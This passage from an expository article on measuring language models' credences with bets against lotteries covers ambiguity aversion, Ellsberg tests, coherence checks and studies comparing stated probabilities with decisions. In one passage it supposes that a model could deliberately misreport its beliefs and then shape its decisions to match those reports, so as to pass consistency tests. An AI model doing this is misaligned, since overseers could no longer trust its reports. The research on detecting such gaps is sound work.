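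| 13 to 17 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 18 or more | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The indexes come out at 0.2 and 0.4, as before. The corrected values add up to 1.2 instead of 1, which reveals the insensitivity. The experimenter can't detect it from a single event and its complement, because their corrected values always add up to 1. Schmidt points out that the second index doesn't apply to an event with only two outcomes. If the straight line is right, the experimenter can also undo the distortion by subtracting 0.10 from 0.28 and dividing by 0.6, which gives the credence of 0.30.

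*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other sets of events whose unknown credences cancel. Its indexes hold under all the popular theories of ambiguity. Abdellaoui and colleagues object to using the indexes to work out a chooser's ranges, because this requires every event's range to have the same width. In their experiment on exam marks, the widths differed between events.

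The indexes vary a lot from person to person. Von Gaudecker and colleagues asked almost 2,200 Dutch people to choose between lotteries and bets on the stock market, in up to six rounds. On average, the matching probabilities of an event and its complement added up to less than 1. But when the researchers sorted people into four types, each with 20% to 30% of the sample, only one type clearly disliked ambiguity. Another slightly preferred it, a third came close to maximizing expected utility, and the fourth chose too erratically to reveal much. Ambiguity aversion carried over from bets on the stock market to bets on climate change, but insensitivity carried over less well. So a measure of insensitivity taken from a model's bets on storms may not be the right one for correcting its bets on elections.

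### Recovering the whole range

Abdellaoui and colleagues recover the range itself with an urn whose contents are only partly known. It holds 100 balls, at least *r* of them red and at least *b* of them blue, and the subject doesn't know the colors of the rest. The experimenter varies *r* and *b* until the subject is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue. The subject's range for the event then matches the possible chances of drawing red, from *r*% to (100 − *b*)%. For the range from 0.5 to 0.7, the urn has at least 50 red balls, at least 30 blue ones and 20 of unknown color. The subject's weight on the worst case applies to both sides of each comparison and cancels, unless it is exactly one half. In that case, any urn whose range has the same midpoint makes the subject indifferent.

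Three experiments tested the method on a total of 233 students. In one, students bet on the color of a chip from a bag after learning the results of earlier draws. When half of those draws had been green, the median width of the range was 0.64 after four draws and 0.10 after a hundred. In another experiment, on temperatures in Paris, combining the ranges with ordinary matching probabilities gave a median weight of 0.80 on the worst case.

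The method is riskier with a language model, because an urn with unknown contents resembles Ellsberg's. Suppose a model judges such urns only by the worst case, but judges storms by weighting the best and worst cases equally. If its credence in the storms ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, its matching probabilities are 0.6 for the storms and 0.4 against them, and the urn it finds equally good has 60 red balls, 40 blue ones and none of unknown color. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model has a single credence of 0.6.

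Schmidt's mixing bets work without a partly unknown urn. In a simple version, the model chooses among three options: a 40% chance of the prize if the event happens, a 60% chance if it doesn't, or a 24% chance either way. A chooser with a credence of 0.6 in the event values all three at 24%, and for a chooser with any other single credence, one of the first two is best. A chooser with a range of credences from 0.5 to 0.7 who considers only the worst case values the first at 20% and the second at 18%, and so takes the third. Repeating the choice with different odds shows where the chooser starts and stops taking the third option. For this kind of chooser, those two points give the ends of the range. For other ambiguity-averse choosers, they may show only part of it.

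### Ellsberg tests on language models

*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* tested GPT-4, then a new model, on Ellsberg's problem and the Allais paradox, which concerns gambles with known chances. GPT-4 chose consistently on the Allais problems but showed the Ellsberg paradox. The paradox disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4 general principles of rational choice.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put six questions about preferences, including an Ellsberg question, to twelve GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus answered four of the six as most people do, Claude 3 Haiku three and Claude 2 one. These totals also cover other kinds of preference, so they are only indirect evidence about ambiguity. Telling models to think as rational investors who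 use expected utility made their answers somewhat more rational.

*Sparks of Rationality*, published in January 2026, offered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. The prize for drawing red was the same for both urns. Some of the models were tested both with and without reasoning. Most chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral, but its choices depended mostly on the order of the options. General caution doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-4B, because when it reasoned about gambles with stated chances, it took the option with the higher expected payoff almost every time.

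However, a model could choose the known urn every time and still have only a small bias. There is no reason to expect more red balls or fewer in the unknown urn, so the two options are nearly tied, and even a slight preference would decide every choice. To measure the bias, the experimenter can lower the number of red balls in the known urn until the model switches. The bias hardly matters for a forecast if the model switches at 49 red balls out of 100, but it matters a great deal if the model switches at 30. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for this switching point in people.

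The sample prompt in *Sparks of Rationality* also pays only if a red ball is drawn. A model that expected the unknown urn to hold few red balls would choose the known urn even if it had no aversion to ambiguity. Offering the same choice with black as the winning color would rule out this explanation.

There seems to be no published Ellsberg test of the newest models, and other recent experiments don't fill the gap. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* gave GPT-4o 30 gambles on urns of 60 to 120 balls, eight of them with fully known contents, but it measured how temperature affects the model's sensitivity to expected utility. A related study by Helzner also covered Claude, but its statistical model can't separate an attitude to ambiguity from distorted beliefs or noise. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a preference-reversal experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, used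 only stated chances.

### An attitude or a famous example

Ellsberg's problem appears in many textbooks, usually with the remark that most people choose the urn with known proportions. A model could repeat that answer without any general dislike of unknown chances. GPT-4 improved after it received principles of rational choice, which could mean that it had been repeating the textbook answer or that it has a real dislike of unknown chances that instructions can override.

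Altered urns can help tell the two apart. Similarly, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* changed the numbers in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, to see whether models of early 2026 would still give their usual answer. For Ellsberg's problem, the experimenter needs urns where an ambiguity-averse chooser would sometimes pick the unknown one. The table compares a chooser who gives the worst case a weight of 0.8 with a model that always picks the known urn. Each urn holds 100 balls, and red wins unless the table gives another rule.

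| Unknown urn | Known urn | Ambiguity-averse chooser | Model that repeats the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue, any proportions | 50 red | known (50% against 20%) | known |
| Ten colors, any proportions | 10 red | unknown (20% against 10%) | known |
| At least 45 red and 45 blue | 40 red | unknown (47% against 40%) | known |
| Red and blue, any proportions; a fair coin picks the winning color after the draw | 48 red | unknown (50% against 48%) | known |

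The ten-color urn comes from Abdellaoui and colleagues. It doesn't work for a chooser with a weight above 0.9, who would take the known urn in that case too. The last two urns work for any weight. An urn with at least 45 red balls is better than one with 40, whatever the other balls are, and the coin makes the chance of winning 50% for every mixture, provided the model notices this.

The experimenter can also keep the structure but replace the urns with something less familiar, such as two suppliers of machine parts, only one of which has published its defect rate. Another option is to announce the contents of the unknown urn and leave the rest of the prompt alone. If the model's choices are just as odd when the prompt states the chances, ambiguity isn't the cause. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) similarly compares people's investment choices when two of three chances are unknown with their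 choices when all three are announced.

A model might still repeat the textbook answer for the standard urns and reason properly about the altered ones. For measuring credences, the origin of the preference matters less than whether it affects bets on real events. A model could avoid Ellsberg's urn every time but still be willing to bet on hurricanes. Testing this requires the matching probabilities of both the hurricane event and its complement. Replacing the lottery's urn with a random number generator in some prompts is also worth trying, in case a choice between an urn and an uncertain event is enough to remind the model of Ellsberg.

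### Events a model would rather not bet on

A model may also avoid a bet because it finds the event objectionable. Suppose the event is that a famine kills more than 100,000 people in a certain country next year. A model that takes the event bet stands to gain from those deaths, so a model trained to be considerate may choose the lottery even when the event bet is more likely to pay.

No study seems to have tested this bias directly on language models. The closest evidence is *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, which tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on investment decisions. Cues unrelated to the payoffs changed the models' recommendations, while their probability estimates stayed close to the correct ones. Something other than the chance of winning can therefore affect a model's choice without affecting the probability it states.

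Measuring the complement helps here too, because a model that dislikes betting on the famine may have no objection to betting against it. But the results depend on which bets it minds. In the first three rows of this table, the model's credence in the famine is 0.30:

| Cause | *m*(E) | *m*(not E) | Sum | Corrected with the complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids betting on the famine | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
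| Avoids both bets | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Avoids betting on it and likes betting against it | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Range from 0.20 to 0.30, considers only the worst case | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The first and last rows have the same matching probabilities, which sum to 0.90. That sum shows there is a distortion, but not whether distaste or ambiguity aversion caused it. The corrected estimate is right if the cause is ambiguity aversion and five points too low if it is distaste. In the third row the two distortions cancel in the sum, so the sum looks normal even though the corrected estimate is ten points too low.

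To separate the causes, the experimenter can offer a bet on an unpleasant event with a known chance. For example, the bet might pay if a patient picked at random from a closed record of 100 patients, 30 of whom died, is one of those who died. This chance is not ambiguous, so a matching probability well below 0.30 would suggest distaste. To test for ambiguity aversion without the distaste, the experimenter can offer a bet on a harmless event that is as hard to predict as the famine, such as a harvest above a given size.

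Changing the prize can also help distinguish dislike of a bet from ambiguity aversion. If taking an unpleasant bet lowers utility by a fixed amount *d*, and winning nothing has zero utility, the model is indifferent when *p* × u(prize) − *d* = *q* × u(prize). The matching probability *q* is then *p* − *d*/u(prize), so a larger prize brings it closer to the credence *p*. The effect of the kind of ambiguity aversion described above doesn't depend on the prize. The test fails if the model finds a larger profit from a famine more objectionable than a smaller one. Giving the winnings to famine relief to avoid this objection creates the same problem as the umbrella, because the money is worth more if the famine happens.

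## Checking the result against other behavior

The hurricane example produced a corrected estimate of 0.659 for more than fifteen named storms. Before calling this number a credence, the experimenter should check whether it fits the model's other choices. Some checks only require measuring more matching probabilities, while others compare the estimate with what the model reports and decides in different tasks.

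### Checks within the method

The simplest check is to offer the model two lotteries with the same prize, such as one that pays if a red ball is drawn from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100, and another that uses an urn with 60. The method assumes that the model prefers a larger chance of winning, and a model that often picks the worse lottery either lacks that preference or isn't reading the numbers.

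The experimenter can then measure matching probabilities for events whose chances are known, such as two dice adding up to seven or more (21/36, or 58.3%). The chances should be easy to calculate, because if the matching probability for a harder event is wrong, the model may have misjudged the chance and then chosen sensibly based on that judgment.

Other checks compare the model's probabilities with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, whether an event ever gets a higher probability than a broader event that contains it, and whether probabilities add up exactly when they should. It links each failure to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. If the agent's probability for an event is *q*, a bet with stake *s* gains *s*(1 − *q*) when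 the event happens and loses *sq* when it doesn't, where a negative stake means selling the bet.

Suppose a model's probability is 0.66 for "more than fifteen named storms" and 0.60 for "at least sixteen named storms", which is the same event. It buys a bet on the first for 66 and sells a bet on the second for 60, and each bet pays 100 if the event happens. If the event happens, the model gains 34 on the first bet and loses 40 on the second. If it doesn't, the model loses 66 on the first and gains 60 on the second. It loses 6 overall either way.

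A model can lose winning chances in the same way, even though matching probabilities aren't prices. It would trade a 66% lottery for the bet on more than fifteen storms, and then trade the bet on at least sixteen for a 60% lottery. Since the two bets are identical, these trades would lower its chance of winning by six percentage points and give it nothing in return.

### Applying the checks to one set of results

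The results in this table are invented. Every storm estimate is corrected with its complement and has a standard error of about 0.008.

| Check | What a credence of 0.66 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urn with 70 red balls or urn with 60 | takes the urn with 70 | 40 times out of 40 |
| Two dice add up to seven or more | 0.583 | 0.58 |
| A 1,024-sided die lands on a prime | 0.168 | 0.18 |
| More than eighteen storms | at most 0.66 | 0.41 |
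| More than fifteen storms, and a hurricane strikes Florida | at most 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Fifteen or fewer; sixteen to eighteen; more than eighteen | sum of 1 | 0.34 + 0.27 + 0.41 = 1.02 |
| Prize of 10 dollars; prize of 10,000 dollars | 0.66 for both | 0.66; 0.65 |
| Three other wordings | 0.66 for each | 0.68; 0.63; 0.70 |
| The whole measurement a week later | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The first three rows show that the model responds to chances and switches at the right probability when the answer is known. If the estimate for the dice bet had been 0.70, interpreting the storm estimates would be of little use.

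The prize row doesn't show a change in the uncorrected numbers. Suppose that with a prize of 10,000 dollars, the matching probability falls from 0.618 to 0.58 for more than fifteen storms, and from 0.300 to 0.27 for fifteen or fewer. The model has become more reluctant to bet on the number of storms, but by about the same amount for both bets, so the corrected estimate hardly changes.

The Florida bet fails its check because the estimate for more than fifteen storms and a Florida hurricane is three percentage points higher than the estimate for more than fifteen storms alone. Every season that fits the first description also fits the second, so the first can't be more likely. The difference is larger than sampling error would normally produce, and the errors in the two estimates must add up to at least three points. People often make the same mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction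 fallacy, because an added detail can make a story more believable.

The estimates vary by about as much from one wording to another. The four estimates average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.71. This interval is wide enough to include an error as large as the one the Florida bet revealed.

It is reasonable to conclude that the model has a credence of about two thirds in more than fifteen storms, but that the method can't measure it to within a percentage point. The experimenter should report 0.67 with the wider interval. If the estimates had ranged from 0.45 to 0.85 across wordings, or the model had taken the worse urn in a third of its choices, the experimenter should have concluded that the choices don't measure a credence. The experimenter should set such limits before collecting the data, because almost any single failure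 can be explained away afterwards.

These checks would take about 4,400 calls for one event. An experimenter with many events can run the urn and dice checks once for each model and prompt, and the other checks on a sample of events.

A model that writes down "67%" every time and compares it with the lottery's probability would pass nearly all of these checks. The checks show that the choices are orderly, but not that the number affects the model's behavior outside the betting task.

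### The state of direct evidence

No published study seems to have run a full matching procedure on a language model with bets on uncertain events. Wang and colleagues came closest, but their uncertain option was a phrase such as "likely to win", so they measured what the phrase was worth to the model. *Sparks of Rationality* compared an urn of unknown contents with a known one, but only at a 50% chance.

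*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely GPT models follow Bayes's rule by repeating experiments in which people had judged which of two cages a sample of balls came from. In some of these experiments, people had stated a probability under the random-draw rule. In the harder experiment, GPT-3.5's efficiency, its chance of success relative to the best possible, was 21.9% below people's, while GPT-4o's was 3.5% above. Following Bayes's rule is different from acting on one's own probabilities, because a model can have the wrong probabilities and still act consistently with them.

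The evidence on whether models' reports and decisions agree therefore comes from related designs.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number for each case could predict everything a model said and did about it. They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

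Each model gave 16 answers about each case. Three were reports: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came without further instructions, and the other twelve presented each of four problems in three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, or that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless screening, or that a bet would gain four points if the patient was ill and lose one otherwise. A model that maximizes its expected score should say yes in all three versions whenever it puts the probability of disease above 20%.

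Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a hidden belief *z* between 0 and 1, and that

log-odds of saying yes = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of *z*),

with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each decision prompt. This is much like a choice curve, except that the belief varies from case to case while the threshold stays fixed.

To test the fit, they inferred *z* for new cases from the reports and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. The score was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

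For the best models, the stated numerical probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The share was considerably lower for weak models. These shares count only the part of each score above 0.5. For instance, if all the answers together scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%.

This supports asking a model for a number instead of running hundreds of choices, but the design favors the stated number in one respect. Smolin and Wilder fixed the scale of *z* by assuming that the stated probability equals *z* on average. Suppose a model's stated probability was 60% whenever it acted as if the chance were 75%. The fit would give a belief of 0.60 and attribute the difference to the decision thresholds. A matching procedure would put the belief at 0.75, because the lottery provides a scale that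 doesn't depend on the stated probability.

GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones, so its stated probabilities and its decisions used nearly the same scale. Weaker models' thresholds were further from the instructed ones, and these models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the higher threshold for bets, since declining a bet guarantees a score of zero. A choice between an event bet and a lottery has no such safe option.

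### Variation from the reasoning before an answer

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a stated probability depends on the reasoning that comes before it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without giving a number. For each case, each model produced five separate lines of reasoning, then five separate probabilities from each line. About half of the variance in the probabilities for a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. If the probabilities for a case had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, those differences alone would produce a standard deviation of about seven.

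Reports and decisions were usually easier to predict from each other when they came after the same reasoning. A stated probability and a choice from separate runs can therefore conflict even if the model is consistent within each run. To compare a matching probability with stated ones, the experimenter should average over many runs of both, with new reasoning each time.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* calculates how large a difference to expect from sampling alone. It compares one probability, reported alongside a decision, with the average of five reports made without any decision in view. If the belief is stable, the average absolute difference should be about

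√(2/π) × √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²/5),

where *σ*₁ is the spread of the probabilities reported with decisions and *σ*₂ the spread of the others. If both are five percentage points, the expected difference is about 4.4 points. Only a larger average difference suggests that the decision changed the belief.

### Decisions that contain more than the report

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about reports. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and in a separate context asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The experimenters knew the true diagnoses.

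The first test checks whether the report includes all the information the model used in deciding. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. If 18 of the 40 (45%) and 12 of the 60 (20%) turn out to have it, the reported probability was correct on average. But the model's decisions separated higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so the model used information that the report left out.

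The second test checks whether the model chooses "yes" more often as its reported probability rises. Neither test assumes anything about how the model values different outcomes. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the behavior is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent that believes its own reports. But passing means only that the tests have failed to refute the reports, because a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass by making its decisions fit those reports.

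The experiment tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the reports didn't. Knowing the decision as well as the report reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama, but only about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at its high setting. Results were better on the second test, which nine combinations clearly passed and only Llama on fever clearly failed. The other six were consistent with passing.

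A model can fail the first test without having a hidden belief that contradicts its report. If it rounds both 28% and 32% to 30%, its decisions may still separate the two groups of patients. Choices between bets and lotteries are meant to recover this detail. An experimenter could run the same test on matching probabilities, using events whose outcomes are known but which the model can't look up. If a separate decision adds less information about the outcome to the matching probability than to the stated one, the matching probability better summarizes what the model knows.

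These results are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, because a report can have more than 90% of the predictive power and still omit enough information for a statistical test to detect. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on the belief they had inferred from all 16 answers, and found that highly capable models' decisions contained little information about the outcome beyond that belief.

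Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's reported probabilities were consistent with each other. A model's probability of heart disease should equal the average of its probabilities when some further fact is true and when it is false, weighted by how likely it considers each case. If it gives 40% when the fact is true, 20% when it is false, and considers both equally likely, it should give 30% before learning which is the case. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical baseline. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so whether probabilities agree with each other and whether they agree with decisions need separate checks.

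### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, reported the worst agreement between beliefs and behavior. They measured seven models' beliefs on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, both as stated probabilities and as token probabilities. They also showed each model a market price for the same question and had it bet part of 100 dollars. A model with a belief of 60% should bet on "yes" if the market price implies 50%, and on "no" if it implies 70%.

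The models took the side their beliefs favored in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often did so in fewer than half. But in a simple case, where the event was a fair coin toss and the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%, GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models placed the best possible bets. The models also chose the same side about 85% to 90% of the time under two different betting goals, so they weren't choosing at random.

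But the design made disagreement likely for reasons other than incoherence. The models received the market price only when they bet, and the prompt told them to form an estimate at that point. A model that gives an estimate of 42% without the price might reasonably raise it to 48% after receiving a price of 45%, and then bet on "yes". Pal and colleagues would count this as a bet against its belief. When the belief is close to the price, a small shift is enough to change which side the model bets on.

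It is also doubtful that the token probabilities represent beliefs, since they measure how strongly a model favors "T" over "F". The published example of the forecasting prompt shows only a bet on "yes", whereas the coin prompt shows a bet on each side. If the example biased models toward "yes", the coin test wouldn't have revealed it. A consistent bias toward one side could also explain why agreement fell below the 50% that random betting would produce.

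The two studies also count agreement differently. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate threshold for each prompt, so a model that always required 35% where it should have required 20% would still count as predictable. Pal and colleagues would count every bet between those two figures as a mistake.

The strength of the models probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Pal and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models, all older than GPT-5.6 Terra. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested six small models of different sizes on the same problems, which shows the effect of strength and reasoning more directly. When the models answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had written in the same reply. When they reasoned first, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B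 did this only 5% to 8% of the time, while the smaller models still made many mistakes. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared switching points with reported probabilities.

In the same experiment, describing the payoffs changed the probabilities. With immediate answers, they shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond sampling noise. So a small model's belief about storms may change once a prize depends on them. Its matching probability and its stated probability could then each accurately measure a different belief.

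The evidence suggests that when strong models reason before answering, their matching probabilities will usually be close to their average stated probabilities. For weaker models or immediate answers, a large difference wouldn't be surprising, and we can't assume that either number predicts other decisions. In both cases, the experimenter should give the model the same information in the two tasks. If the betting prompt includes a market price, the prompt that asks for a probability should include it too.

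### Betting on its own answer

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a task that resembles a matching choice, with the model's own correctness as the event. In the Delegate Game, a model is given a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose results on earlier questions it has seen. Its goal is to maximize the number of questions the team gets right. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, passing is like taking a lottery with a 60% chance of winning, and answering is like betting that its own answer is correct. The model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 60%.

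Models in the game never give a confidence rating, so they can't succeed by writing a plausible number. Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on multiple-choice and short-answer questions about science and obscure facts. Each model had already answered all the questions itself in a separate test. The main measure was the correlation between getting a question right in that test and choosing to answer it in the game, controlling for visible signs of the question's difficulty, such as its topic and length.

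Many models showed a positive correlation, and newer models generally did better, but the highest correlation was only 0.3. This measure is strict, because a model that uses its confidence perfectly can still score low if it is confident of wrong answers. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with how widely the model had spread its token probabilities over the possible answers. This correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model.

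Several of the reasons for these modest results would also affect a matching procedure. Some models rarely passed a question on, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned toward answering. A preference for answering would push a matching procedure's estimates toward 1. Models also gave a different answer in the game than in the earlier test almost 30% of the time, so the event they were betting on had sometimes changed.

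A more serious problem is that the models seemed to judge how hard a question would be for a person. Ackerman asked them what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Together with the visible signs of difficulty, these estimates often predicted a model's choices at least as well as its own confidence did. A choice can therefore reflect what the model thinks a typical person would know. Keeling and Street raised the same worry about stated probabilities.

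The Delegate Game doesn't produce a matching probability, because it doesn't vary the teammate's accuracy for each question until the model switches. The teammate's overall record may also be a poor guide to a particular question, since a teammate who is right 60% of the time will do worse on hard questions. Both problems would be solved by replacing the teammate with an urn and having the model bet on an answer it has already given.

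*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) used a very similar method with people. After stating a belief, participants chose between a gamble that paid three dollars if the belief was within three percentage points of the true value and a lottery that paid three dollars with a known chance. They stated the chance at which they would switch between the two, and the experimenters explained this question to them as a list of choices. With a language model, the experimenter could also check whether answers with a matching probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time.
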